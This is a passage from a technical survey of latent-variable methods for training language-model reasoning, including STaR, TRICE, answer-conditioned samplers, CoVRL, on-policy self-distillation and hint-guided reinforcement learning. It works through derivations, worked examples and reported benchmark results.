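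This is good evidence that the model memorized its rationales, but part of the effect comes from the set-up. The team's version of STaR trained in each round until the loss fell below 0.01 or the round reached its step limit, which rose from 40 to 200. Each task had about 150 questions, so there was little text to memorize. CommonsenseQA, where STaR had clearly beaten direct answering, has about 65 times as many training questions.

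The loss figures also don't show how much the memorization reduced accuracy. Rejection sampling provides a partial test because, like TRICE, it generates new rationales at every step, but it doesn't store any. It scored 24.4 points higher than STaR on GSM8K, as expected if memorization lowered STaR's accuracy, but only 2.6 points higher on BIG-Bench Hard, where the loss evidence comes from. Most of TRICE's lead on BIG-Bench Hard must therefore come from something else, such as its stored rationales, larger batches or control variate. A version of STaR with shorter rounds would have tested the memorization explanation more directly.

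TRICE also dropped greedy decoding, which Zelikman and colleagues had used to limit correct answers with bad reasoning. Phan and colleagues found some of these answers, but performance still improved on most tasks, perhaps because PaLM 2-M was stronger than GPT-J. They did not formally evaluate the reasoning, only whether the answers were correct.

### Later work

It is unclear whether anyone outside the original team has tested TRICE, and later work on the latent-variable view has largely taken other approaches. Yao and colleagues kept rejection sampling but varied the number of attempts per question, based on how often attempts succeed and how large their gradients are. They report that training was two to four times faster than with a uniform number of attempts. They also raise the staleness problem, suggesting that TRICE's "lazy update" of stored rationales may not suit training that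 relies on fresh text from the current model.

*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) avoids posterior sampling. Its objective is the average of log p(y|x,z) over unaided rationales, like the logarithmic reward described earlier. This average is at most log p(y|x), and the gap is the KL divergence from the prior to the posterior.

Other researchers train a model to sample from the posterior, as Zhou and colleagues do with a sampler that sees the answer. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) gives a reason to prefer this to MCMC. It predicts that methods using MCMC with right-or-wrong feedback will generalize poorly to problems where correct reasoning is hard to find. TRICE runs a separate chain for each question, and the chains share information only through the model that generates the proposals. A trained sampler could apply patterns from the posteriors of solved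 questions to questions the model has never solved.

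## Training a separate sampler that sees the answer

A trained sampler is a language model that is given a question and its correct answer and learns to sample rationales from the posterior. The reasoning model, which is given only the question, then trains on these rationales. Putting the answer in a prompt as a hint gives a model the same information without this training. Training the sampler takes extra computation, but the same sampler can be used for every question.

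### A lower bound on the log-likelihood

The objective for both models comes from variational inference, which replaces a sum that nobody can compute with a lower bound that sampling can estimate. The first step multiplies and divides each term of the sum by q:

log p(y|x) = log Σ_z q(z|x,y) [p(z|x) p(y|x,z) / q(z|x,y)]

The right side is now the log of an average over the sampler's rationales. The log of an average is never smaller than the average of the logs (Jensen's inequality), so

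log p(y|x) ≥ E_q[log p(y|x,z)] − KL(q(z|x,y) ‖ p(z|x))

The right side of this inequality is the evidence lower bound (ELBO). Its first term is high when the sampler's rationales make the correct answer probable. Its second term penalizes rationales that the reasoning model would be unlikely to write without seeing the answer.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the gap. The product p(z|x) p(y|x,z) equals p(y|x) p(z|x,y), and substituting this into the bracket gives

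ELBO = log p(y|x) − KL(q(z|x,y) ‖ p(z|x,y))

The gap is therefore the reverse divergence, from the sampler to the posterior, and it is zero only when the two match. Since p(y|x) doesn't depend on the sampler, any change to the sampler that raises the bound brings the sampler closer to the posterior, which is an approximate E-step. If the sampler is fixed, raising the bound by changing the reasoning model amounts to fine-tuning that model on the sampler's rationales, which is the M-step.

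In the cake example, all four samplers in the table always reach the correct answer, so the first term of the bound is 0. The bound then equals the negative of the penalty, and it is highest for the sampler with the smallest penalty.

| Sampler | Penalty, KL to prior | Bound | Gap to log p(y\|x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior (A 2/3, B 1/3) | 1.90 | −1.90 | 0 |
| Always A | 2.30 | −2.30 | 0.41 |
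| Hinted model after the filter (A 2/9, B 7/9) | 2.31 | −2.31 | 0.41 |
| Always B | 3.00 | −3.00 | 1.10 |

A sampler that writes only the sound rationale scores almost the same as one that writes the unsound rationale 78% of the time. This is because the bound measures how far a sampler is from the model's own successful reasoning, not whether that reasoning makes sense.

With a 0-or-1 check, the bound is minus infinity for any sampler that sometimes writes C. The problem is less severe when the reasoning model samples an answer after the rationale, because the correct answer then has at least a small probability given most rationales.

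### Several rationales per question

Drawing K rationales and averaging their importance weights before taking the log gives a tighter bound:

ELBO_K = E[log (1/K) Σ_k w_k], where w_k = p(z_k|x) p(y|x,z_k) / q(z_k|x,y)

The ordinary ELBO is the case K = 1. The bound never falls as K grows, and it never exceeds log p(y|x). For the filtered hinted sampler in the table, it rises from −2.31 with one rationale to −2.17 with two and −1.96 with ten, while the true log p(y|x) is −1.90. These bounds correspond to accuracies of at least 0.10, 0.11 and 0.14, and the true accuracy is 0.15.

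The gradient of this bound with respect to the reasoning model's parameters is a weighted average over the K rationales, with each weight divided by the sum of all K weights. This is the same normalization that partly corrects the proportions of hinted rationales.

If the sampler matched the posterior exactly, every weight would equal p(y|x), which is 0.15 in the cake example, and the estimate would have no variance. But small mismatches per token add up over a long text, as they do with prompted hints. If the log of each token's factor varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, a 4,000-token trace whose log weight is one standard deviation above average has more than 500 times the weight of a trace with the average log weight. Training on eight traces therefore often amounts to training on one, which is the problem the extra samples were supposed to solve.

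### Shrinking rationales and pasted answers

Phan and colleagues tried training a sampler before settling on the Markov chain in TRICE. They considered variational EM but expected it to be difficult for discrete variables such as text, so they used reweighted wake-sleep. This method draws several rationales from the sampler, assigns them normalized importance weights, and trains both the reasoning model and the sampler to make the highly weighted ones more probable.

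In some runs, the rationales became shorter and shorter until both models wrote none. Phan and colleagues trace part of this to the weights. The sampler tends to pick tokens to which it assigns a higher probability than the reasoning model does, so the typical factor in a weight is below 1. Rare tokens with very large factors bring the average weight up to 1, but a small number of samples will usually include none of them. Longer rationales therefore tend to get lower weights. If the typical factor is 0.98, a 20-token rationale has a weight of about 0.67 and a 100-token one about 0.13. Training then favours the short rationale unless it is much less likely to be correct, which makes the next batch even shorter.

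Careful initialization and tuning of the learning rate sometimes prevented the collapse, but then the sampler learned to imitate the unaided model almost to the end of the rationale and insert the correct answer. In one example, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150%. The sampler took the new value to be 150% of $80,000, or $120,000, and subtracted the total cost of $130,000 to get a loss of $10,000. It then gave the answer as 70000, which is correct but contradicts the loss it had just calculated. The unaided model made the same mistake and answered −10000.

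To measure this, Phan and colleagues split the divergence between the sampler and the unaided model at the point where the answer section begins. In one run, the divergence was about 0.61 nats (the unit of divergence when using natural logarithms) before that point and about 42.5 nats after it. The sampler's reasoning was therefore nearly the same as if it had never seen the answer. A divergence of 42.5 nats means that after writing that reasoning, the unaided model would give the sampler's answer less than once in a billion billion attempts.

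Pasting the correct answer onto a rationale does not raise the exact lower bound. Suppose a rationale points to a wrong answer, and the reasoning model has probability ε of giving the correct answer after it. If the rationale stops before the answer, the first term of the bound is log ε. If the sampler adds the correct answer to the rationale, the first term rises to 0, but the penalty grows by log(1/ε), so the total is the same. The weakness is in the estimate from a few samples, because normalized weights only compare rationales with each other. When every sample for a question ends in a pasted answer, all of the raw weights are tiny, but they still add up to 1 after normalization, and the models train on those samples at full strength.

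### Forward instead of reverse divergence

Zhou and colleagues ran into a related problem when they trained a sampler by raising the lower bound directly, which reduces the reverse divergence. This can work as reinforcement learning, where the sampler writes a rationale and receives the reward

log p(y|x,z) − log [q(z|x,y) / p(z|x)]

The first part is high if the rationale makes the correct answer probable, and the second lowers the reward for text that the reasoning model would not have written. All the training text comes from the sampler. This training behaved unexpectedly in pilot experiments, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that the sampler struggles to use the answer without taking shortcuts, such as copying answer tokens into the reasoning. They mention this only briefly and don't measure how often the answer leaked into the reasoning.

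Their alternative reduces the forward divergence, KL(p(z|x,y) ‖ q(z|x,y)), which averages over the posterior and so requires rationales drawn from it. To supply them, the reasoning model writes M rationales without seeing the answer. Each rationale's weight is the probability that it leads to a correct answer, divided by the sum of these probabilities over all M rationales. The sampler then trains on the weighted rationales with the answer in its prompt, so it learns what the reasoning model tends to write when that model succeeds. The reasoning model can't copy an answer it hasn't seen, so the training text contains no leaked answers for the sampler to imitate.

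With enough attempts, the weighted rationales follow the posterior, as in rejection sampling, so a sampler that fits them perfectly would match it.

The direction of the divergence can't fully explain the difference, because reweighted wake-sleep also trains its sampler on an estimate of the forward divergence. But it draws the rationales from the sampler itself, and the weights are supposed to correct for that. If the sampler pastes answers into its rationales, those rationales end up in its next training set. Drawing rationales from the unaided model avoids this feedback.

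It also brings back a drawback of rejection sampling. If all M unaided attempts at a question fail, the sampler gets no training examples from that question. The sampler has to learn from easier questions how to use an answer, then apply this to the hard ones, where the reasoning model most needs help.

### The training procedure

The full algorithm alternates between training the sampler by the forward divergence and training the reasoning model by the multi-sample bound. Zhou and colleagues ran it for a single round. Their main experiments with Qwen3-4B-Base had six steps:

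1. They fine-tuned one copy of the base model on their dataset of maths and code problems with stronger models' reasoning traces. This copy became the initial reasoning model.
2. They fine-tuned a second copy on the same dataset, with the answer in the prompt, as the sampler.
3. The sampler wrote eight traces for each problem.
4. The initial reasoning model wrote eight answers after each trace, and a program checked them.
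5. The program computed a weight for each trace and kept the trace with the highest weight for each problem.
6. They trained the final model on the selected traces together with the original dataset.

The weight in step 5 is

(p(z|x) / q(z|x,y))^(1/T) × (fraction of the eight answers that are correct)

where T is the number of tokens in the trace. Taking the T-th root replaces the product of all the per-token factors with their geometric mean. This removes most of the variance, and it also removes the systematic penalty on long traces that had contributed to the collapse in reweighted wake-sleep. Zhou and colleagues found that the raw ratio was strongly correlated with length in their own data.

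The root also biases the weights by removing most of the correction they were meant to provide. In the cake example, the hinted samples had weights of 0.5 for A and 0.071 for B. If each rationale is 20 tokens long, taking the 20th root changes these to 0.97 and 0.88. Even with unlimited samples, B would then make up 76% of the weighted data, close to the 78% without weights and far from the posterior's 33%. The effect is larger for longer traces. If two 4,000-token traces have log-ratios of −40 and −80, their exact weights differ by a factor of e^40, but their normalized weights differ by only 1%. In practice, the weighting then depends mostly on the fraction of correct answers, and the ratio matters mainly for choosing between traces that lead to the correct answer equally often.

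The fraction is one of two unbiased estimates of how likely a trace is to lead to a correct answer. The other estimates the sum of the model's probabilities for all accepted wordings of the answer, using one wording chosen at random. This method is exact if there is only one accepted wording. With n wordings and a true probability p, its variance can be as high as (n − 1)p², whereas checking a sampled answer has a variance of p(1 − p). Checking therefore has the lower worst-case variance when p exceeds 1/n. For ten wordings and a probability of one half, the variance is 0.25 for checking and up to 2.25 for the other method.

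### Results with Qwen3-4B

Zhou and colleagues compared the final model with a distilled baseline trained only on the original traces from the stronger models. They also tested a version in which the initial reasoning model wrote the additional traces without seeing the answer.

| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | Maths average (%) | Code, science and general average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.38 | 18.26 |
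| Original traces only (distilled baseline) | 51.35 | 40.40 |
| With added traces, written without the answer | 48.18 | 37.80 |
| With added traces, written by the sampler | 55.72 | 46.12 |

The maths average covers five test sets, including the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The sampler's traces raised it by 4.4 points over the distilled baseline, while traces written without the answer lowered it by 3.2. More text from the student model was therefore not enough to produce the gain. Access to the answer made a difference of 7.5 points. The largest improvement on a single test was on medium-difficulty programming problems, where accuracy rose from 19.5% to 33.7%.

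This is the opposite of what Lee, Lee and colleagues found when they prompted Qwen3-8B with the answer and trained a copy on the resulting maths solutions. The results could differ because the sampler had learned from traces that don't start from a known answer. But the models also differed in ability before training. Qwen3-8B could already solve nearly all of the MATH-500 problems, while Qwen3-4B-Base solved fewer than half and had much more to gain from almost any good data.

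The "answer" in the sampler's prompt can also be a complete worked solution. One printed example asks what kind of figure an equiangular parallelogram is, with five options, and the solution in the prompt defines each option and explains why only "rectangle" fits. The sampler then writes a long trace. It begins as if seeing the problem for the first time, considers the options one by one, and repeatedly questions a conclusion it has already reached. The 7.5 points therefore measure the value of a hint that may include most of the reasoning, and a sampler that saw only the letter of the correct option might do worse.

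Both the initial reasoning model and the sampler learned from stronger models' traces, and the final model trained on those traces again, so these experiments don't test pure self-teaching. They also stop after one round, whereas EM alternates repeatedly between the two models. It is unknown whether a second round would help.

A smaller experiment followed the algorithm more closely. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 problems, using all eight of the sampler's traces with their weights and none of the original traces. The model averaged 45.4% on maths, compared with 40.4% for one trained on the original traces for the same problems. Both models were trained for the same number of steps, but the first had eight different traces per problem instead of one, so some of the gain may come from variety. Adding the original traces lowered the score slightly, to 44.2%. In the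 same setting, replacing the fraction of correct answers with the raw probability of the reference answer reduced the maths average to 43.0%, while the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities did as well as the fraction.

In another version, the sampler trained on the other 15,710 problems and wrote traces for 1,000 unseen ones. The final model's maths average was 45.7%, essentially the same as before. The sampler's skill transferred to new problems, which supports the main reason for training one instead of running a separate Markov chain for each question. The result doesn't show that the skill extends to problems the reasoning model can't solve, because the 1,000 problems were sampled uniformly from the dataset, not chosen for difficulty.

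The gains were smallest for the largest model. The best version of the method beat the distilled baseline by 4.2 points on maths with Qwen3-8B-Base, by 3.1 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and by 1.7 with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

### Other ways to train the sampler

The Qwen2.5 experiments include a rival sampler from *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025), which trains a model to write explanations for a student model. The reward combines how probable the correct solution is for the student given the explanation and how natural the explanation is for the student given only the question. Zhou and colleagues point out that these correspond to the two parts of the reverse-divergence reward.

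Students trained on these explanations averaged 47.6% on maths with the 7-billion-parameter model and 70.4% with the 32-billion-parameter model. The four 7-billion-parameter versions of the forward-divergence method scored between 47.9% and 49.0%, and the two with 32 billion parameters scored 71.2% and 72.0%. The reverse-style reward can evidently produce a useful sampler. The forward-divergence method did slightly better, but the methods also differ in how they weight and select traces, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the divergence.

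In *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, Hu and colleagues train a language model as a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, to approximate the posterior. Ordinary reinforcement learning moves a model towards the output with the highest reward, but a GFlowNet learns to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward. If the reward is p(z|x) p(y|x,z), that distribution is the posterior, and training doesn't require computing p(y|x). In the cake example, the rewards are 0.10 for A, 0.05 for B and 0 for C. A model that maximized reward would always write A, while a perfectly trained GFlowNet would write A two thirds of the time and B one third. Hu and colleagues use the trained sampler in an EM-like loop, as TRICE uses its Markov chain.

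LaTRO (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2024) also starts from the lower bound, but its q isn't conditioned on the answer. LaTRO sets q equal to the prior, which makes the penalty zero. It then trains the model by reinforcement learning with the logarithmic reward described earlier, log p(y|x,z). This avoids training a separate sampler, but the model can't use the answer to sample rationales for hard questions. Zhou and colleagues cite both LaTRO and BRiTE (Zhong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) as methods that model the reasoning and the answer separately.

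### One model in both roles

A sampler can fit the posterior well while the reasoning model gets no better at answering questions unaided. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* argues that the penalty in the lower bound doesn't prevent this. The penalty discourages the sampler from writing text that is improbable under the unaided model, but the sampler may still leave out many of the rationales that the unaided model often writes. The model then gets little training on those rationales, although it will keep producing them at test time.

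The CoVRL method uses the same model with two prompts. One asks for reasoning and then an answer, while the other gives the correct answer first and asks for the reasoning. For each training example, the program picks a prompt at random, with equal probability by default. Because both prompts use the same weights, what the model learns from answer-guided rationales also affects how it reasons without the answer.

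In the lower bound, CoVRL replaces q with a composite distribution that averages the two prompts' probabilities for each next token:

p'(next token) = ½ p(next token | question) + ½ q(next token | question, answer)

CoVRL samples a whole rationale from one prompt, because sampling from the composite distribution p' directly would mean running both prompts for every token. It then runs the finished text through the model under both prompts and reweights each token by the ratio of its probability under p' to its probability under the prompt that produced it. The reward is the model's log-probability of the reference answer after the rationale, so training needs no separate program to check answers. A penalty keeps p' close to the unaided distribution, and a further loss trains the model to predict the answer from rationales with above-average rewards.

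Averaging makes the weights more stable, because no ratio can fall below one half. If the answer-guided prompt gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the unaided prompt gives it 0.01, the ordinary importance weight is about 0.011, but the composite ratio is 0.455/0.9, or about 0.51. CoVRL also clips the ratios token by token in its policy update. But averaging also means that the weighted samples follow the composite distribution rather than the posterior. A token that gives away the answer still has a weight of about one half, so the penalty has to discourage it.

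CoVRL is closer to self-teaching than the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, because it trains a base model without first fine-tuning it on a stronger model's traces. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on non-mathematical questions and tested it on nine benchmarks, six of them in maths. Its average score rose from 37.8% to 50.2%. The average rose by 14.0 points for Qwen2.5-14B, 8.6 for Qwen3-8B and 5.4 for Qwen3-14B.

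The team also retrained Qwen2.5-7B, with the same data and reinforcement learning settings, using five other methods that take the model's probability of the reference answer as a training signal. One of these, RAVR (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), samples rationales from the question and the reference answer, while the other four sample from the question alone.

| Method, as retrained for the CoVRL comparison | Answer in view while sampling | Average over nine benchmarks (%) |
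|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 37.8 |
| LaTRO | no | 44.7 |
| JLB | no | 46.5 |
| VeriFree | no | 47.1 |
| RAVR | yes | 47.8 |
| RLPR | no | 47.9 |
| CoVRL | half of the time | 50.2 |

The CoVRL team ran these experiments, and the other methods might do better with settings chosen for them. The table gives little evidence that showing the sampler the answer is enough. RAVR and RLPR score almost the same, although only RAVR uses the answer while sampling. The four methods that don't use the answer differ by up to 3.2 points, more than CoVRL's 2.3-point lead over RLPR, so other details of the objective matter at least as much in this comparison.

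Varying the mixture within CoVRL is a more direct test, since the rest of the method stays the same. Sampling with the answer 90% of the time worked better than sampling with it 10% of the time, which the team attributes to the guidance the answer provides. An even split worked better than either, which the team attributes to the mismatch between training with the answer and being tested without it. When the model rarely saw the answer, its rationales also became shorter. According to the team, the reward was hard to raise, so the model reduced the penalty instead, which is easier with less text.

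## Using hints while the model trains on its own attempts

CoVRL still generates about half of its training text from prompts that contain the answer. Even when this text is correct, it can be a poor example because the model would rarely write it without the hint. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how much a hint can change a model's responses. They picked 100 maths problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved in one to four of eight attempts, then had the model solve them again with a complete correct solution in the prompt. The average response shrank from 13,054 tokens to 1,873. Words that express doubt or a change of mind, such as "wait", "perhaps" and "check", fell from 182.5 per response to 8.8.

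Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses written with hints or 800 written without them. Training on unhinted responses lowered its accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 54.8% to 51.0%, while training on hinted ones lowered it to 20.2%. On MATH-500, accuracy fell from 92.2% to 90.9% with unhinted responses and to 65.5% with hinted ones. They conclude that the model learned a confident style that works only when it can see the solution. But the hinted responses were also about six times shorter, so the experiment can't show whether accuracy fell because they expressed less doubt or because they included less working.

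One way to avoid this mismatch is to train only on attempts the model writes without a hint, and to use the answer to judge the tokens in those attempts. Another is to add hints only to questions where every attempt without a hint fails.

### Scoring an unhinted attempt token by token

In on-policy self-distillation, one model acts as both student and teacher. "On-policy" means that the model being trained writes the training text. The student gets only the question and writes an attempt. The teacher is the same model with extra information in its prompt, such as the answer or a reference solution. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calls its version OPSD. OPSD runs the student's finished attempt through the model under both prompts and compares the two next-token distributions at every position, so the teacher doesn't write anything.

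With s for the extra information, z_<t for the tokens before position t, and T for the length of the attempt, the loss is

L = E_{z∼p(z|x)} [ (1/T) Σ_t D( p(·|x,s,z_<t) ‖ p(·|x,z_<t) ) ]

D is a divergence such as KL. Training keeps the teacher's distribution fixed and updates only the student's. Zhao and colleagues contrast this with STaR, which learns nothing from a failed attempt and treats all the tokens of a successful attempt the same way.

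Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, developed a similar method, SDPO. Its teacher sees a successful attempt at the same question from the current batch, or feedback such as the error message from a program that crashed. They show that the update is a form of reinforcement learning in which each token has its own reward:

d_t = log p(z_t|x,s,z_<t) − log p(z_t|x,z_<t)

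The update makes a token more probable if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, and less probable if the teacher gives it a lower one.

### What an exact teacher would do

Suppose the teacher were the true posterior instead of a prompted model. Let V(z_<t) be the probability that the student will reach the correct answer if it continues from z_<t. Li, Hong and Lan (2026), in *Localizing Credit at the Divergence*, apply Bayes' rule to one token at a time:

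p(z_t|x,y,z_<t) = p(z_t|x,z_<t) × V(z_≤t) / V(z_<t)

An exact teacher therefore raises a token's probability if the token makes success more likely, and lowers it otherwise. The token's reward d_t is then log V(z_≤t) − log V(z_<t), the change in the log-probability of success.

In the cake example, suppose rationales A and C both open with "Each" (as in "Each tray holds 2 cakes") and B opens with "Add". The student writes "Each" with probability 0.95, but then reaches the correct answer only 10.5% of the time, compared with 15% before it has written anything. The exact teacher lowers the probability of "Each" from 0.95 to 0.67 and raises that of "Add" from 0.05 to 0.33. The opening of the sound rationale, A, therefore gets a reward of −0.35, because the student usually goes wrong after it. The next step of A, where the student brings in the second tray, gets +2.25.

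These rewards add up to −log p(y|x) over any correct attempt, which is 1.90 here for both A and B. An attempt that ends in a wrong answer gets minus infinity. Because the rewards are logarithmic, two steps that multiply the chance of success by the same factor get the same reward. *Can We Trust the Teacher?* (2026) gives the example of a step that raises the chance from 0.1 to 0.2 and one that raises it from 0.4 to 0.8, which both get log 2 although the second adds four times as much to expected accuracy.

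A prompted teacher has the same form, but its content isn't guaranteed to be the same. In *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) justify the Bayesian reading by assuming that the model's predictions with and without the extra information are conditional distributions of one joint distribution over attempts and feedback. They call this an interpretation, since training doesn't enforce it. Even under this assumption, d_t measures how much a token helps to predict the feedback s. That equals a change in the chance of success only if s is just the verdict that the attempt succeeded. In one of their coding examples, a stock phrase like "To solve this problem efficiently" received rewards as high as those for the choice of algorithm.

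Li and colleagues measured how far a bare answer shifts the teacher. Over 1,024 attempts per benchmark by Qwen3-8B, the average size of d_t was 0.039 nats on AIME problems, where the answer is a short number, and most of the visible change came near the end of the attempt. With complete worked solutions, on two other benchmarks, the average was 0.53 and 0.90 nats. They conclude that an answer alone gives too little information about the intermediate steps. The small average isn't enough to show this, because at the 22% accuracy they report for this model on AIME, an exact teacher's rewards would add up to only 1.5 nats over a correct attempt of hundreds of tokens. The position of the signal is better evidence, since an exact teacher's signal would appear wherever the chance of success changes, and many attempts go wrong long before the last line.

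Li and colleagues address this by showing the teacher a successful attempt from the same group along with the answer. The signal is then strongest where a failed attempt first departs from the successful one. They report gains over GRPO of more than five points on AIME with both Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. The successful attempt is an exact sample from the posterior, by the argument for rejection sampling, but the teacher that is given it is still a prompted model.

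### Gains in the original experiments

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on up to 30,000 maths problems with reference solutions from the OpenThoughts dataset. They tested the models without solutions in the prompt on three maths competitions, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025.

| Average accuracy on three competitions (%) | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 37.1 | 61.2 | 61.8 |
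| Fine-tuned on the reference solutions | 35.8 | 58.6 | 59.8 |
| GRPO, best checkpoints | 37.7 | 62.7 | 64.0 |
| OPSD, after 100 steps | 42.5 | 61.4 | 63.4 |
| OPSD, best checkpoints | 43.4 | 63.6 | 64.8 |

The gain is clear for the smallest model, but for the larger two, OPSD beat GRPO only at its best checkpoints, which the team picked separately for each competition by test accuracy. OPSD used much less compute, generating one attempt of 1,024 tokens per problem compared with eight of up to 16,000 for GRPO. However, its performance could collapse after more than 100 training steps. The teacher and student also disagreed far more about words such as "wait" and "so" than about mathematical terms, so the team capped each word's contribution to the loss to keep style from dominating.

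Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with SDPO on programming problems from LiveCodeBench and reached 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. On science questions and tool use, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B-Instruct averaged 70.2% with SDPO and 66.6% with GRPO. The largest gain was on chemistry questions with the Olmo model, which reached 80.0% with SDPO and 57.5% with the better of two GRPO versions.

### Whether the extra information causes the gains

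In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated both sets of experiments, changing one thing at a time. For OPSD, they replaced the reference solution with the solution to a different problem, or left it out. They also varied the teacher's "thinking mode", a Qwen3 setting that makes the model write long, self-correcting reasoning before its answer. Zhao and colleagues had used a teacher with this mode on and a student with it off.

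| Qwen3-8B, average accuracy on the same competitions (%) | Tested with thinking on | Tested with thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 63.1 | 19.3 |
| Thinking teacher, correct solution | 65.0 | 33.1 |
| Thinking teacher, another problem's solution | 65.1 | 33.2 |
| Thinking teacher, no solution | 65.3 | 44.6 |
| Non-thinking teacher, correct solution | 64.6 | 19.5 |
| Non-thinking teacher, no solution | 64.5 | 20.4 |

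The correct solution made no useful difference in any of these comparisons, and in one it lowered the score by 11.5 points. The large gains with thinking off came from the teacher's use of thinking mode. Students of a thinking teacher wrote much longer responses and often produced the marker that closes a thinking section, although none was open. They had learned to reason at length in a mode meant for short answers. This improved their accuracy, but the improvement didn't depend on conditioning on the answer.

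SDPO's coding result doesn't show whether the method helps on new problems, because the model was tested on problems it had trained on. Hübotter and colleagues trained on all the LiveCodeBench problems with half of each problem's test cases removed, then evaluated on the same problems with every test case. Adhinarta and colleagues instead split the problems into two halves, trained on one for 200 steps and tested on the other. On the unseen half, GRPO raised accuracy by 3.7 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.9 for Qwen3-14B and 2.6 for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, while SDPO lowered it by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points respectively.

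The science results replicated better because the original experiments had used separate test questions. In the repeat with Qwen3-8B, SDPO still beat GRPO in chemistry, 77.7% to 68.9%. It was about level with GRPO in biology, physics and materials science, and 12.8 points behind in tool use. But training with SDPO on any one science lowered average accuracy in the other domains by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while GRPO raised it slightly.

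Adhinarta and colleagues also prove a result that allows a more direct check. They consider a softened version of the exact teacher, which makes correct attempts more probable without ruling out wrong ones. For a single question, moving the student towards this teacher changes the weights in the same direction as raising expected reward. They then compared real updates with the GRPO gradient on held-out maths problems, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. For Qwen3-8B, the similarity was +0.118 for GRPO on the training problems and between −0.172 and −0.157 for all the versions of OPSD, so the prompted teacher is evidently far from the exact one. However, the similarity is a poor guide to the results of longer training, since it is negative even for the students whose accuracy with thinking off rose so much.

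In *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether token rewards distinguish good attempts from bad. With an exact teacher, the total reward for each attempt would separate them perfectly. For gpt-oss-20b on the 2025 AIME, another model wrote a helpful and a misleading explanation for each attempt, and the score compared the attempt's token probabilities under the two. A randomly chosen correct attempt outscored a randomly chosen wrong one 50.5% of the time, which is about chance. Five ways of training with such scores gave accuracies of 24.2% to 33.9%, while GRPO with only the final verdict reached 64.2%. On biology questions, where Qwen3-8B's teacher saw the correct option, correct attempts outscored wrong ones 81 to 92% of the time, and SDPO training raised held-out accuracy substantially.

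Training directly on hinted rationales produced a similar split between maths and multiple-choice questions. The reason here may be that knowing the answer does little to identify which step of a long derivation went wrong.

Giving the teacher more information can lower the trained model's accuracy. Kim and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with SDPO on maths problems, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell by about 40% when the teacher saw complete solutions. Accuracy still fell, but by less, when the teacher saw only the final write-up without the long reasoning. GRPO raised accuracy from 54.7% to 56.0%. *CEPO* (2026) reports that OPSD and SDPO lowered a model's accuracy on four of five benchmarks.

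*DemoPSD* (2026) attributes the problem to training the student to match the teacher at every token. When the teacher is confident about the next number only because it has the solution, a student without the solution can match it only by memorizing the number or guessing. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) therefore uses the answer check to determine whether a token becomes more or less probable, and uses the teacher only to set the size of the change. Tokens to which the teacher gives a higher probability get a larger increase in a correct attempt and a smaller decrease in a wrong one. The reference solution can no longer push the student towards tokens the student didn't write. However, the direction of the change comes from GRPO, which provides no direction when every attempt at a question fails.

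### Adding hints only where every attempt fails

When every attempt at a question fails, all the rewards equal the group's average and GRPO makes no update. Hint-guided reinforcement learning has the model try such questions again with help. In an example from *GHPO* (2025), the program adds the first half of the reference solution to a problem that the model keeps failing, and at least one of the new attempts succeeds. According to *ADHint* (2025), other methods shorten the hints as training proceeds, mix several lengths within a group, or search for a suitable length for each question.

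*Teach to Learn* (2026) writes the loss for this family of methods as the usual GRPO loss on unhinted attempts plus a second GRPO loss on hinted ones. The methods differ mainly in how they keep the second loss from teaching the model to rely on hints.

*Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the hint h in the prompt during the update, so training raises log p(z|x,h), whereas STaR raises log p(z|x). The model therefore trains on each text under the same prompt that produced it, which removes the mismatch within training. Its performance without hints improves only if what it learns with them carries over through the shared weights. The method adds hints when no attempt in a group succeeds and uses none at test time.

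*Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (2025) updates the model under the plain prompt and keeps the importance weight that STaR leaves out. The paper proves that a small step of this kind beats plain GRPO on average if the hinted attempts have a positive average advantage. It also says the benefit is larger when the unhinted model has some chance of success. One would expect this, because the weights cancel much of a hint's advantage on the hardest questions.

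A hint can also be the opening of a solution that the model has to continue. *POPE* (2026) takes short openings from human-written or other trusted solutions. It uses them to guide the model's attempts rather than as text to imitate, because a solution can be a useful guide even when it is a poor training target. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) takes its openings from correct attempts that the starting model produced earlier through rejection sampling, so they are parts of samples from that model's own posterior. It trains on each problem both with and without the opening and blocks the gradient on the opening's tokens, so the model learns to continue the opening but not to write it.

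Training with a supplied opening helps less without the hint if the model rarely writes a similar opening by itself. Suppose it writes a useful opening once in a thousand attempts and then finishes correctly 10% of the time. If training with the opening supplied raises that 10% to 90%, the share of all attempts that succeed this way rises from 1 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000. Most groups of attempts at the plain question would still contain no success. The gain becomes large only if the model also learns to produce the opening, or if the skill transfers to other ways of solving the problem.

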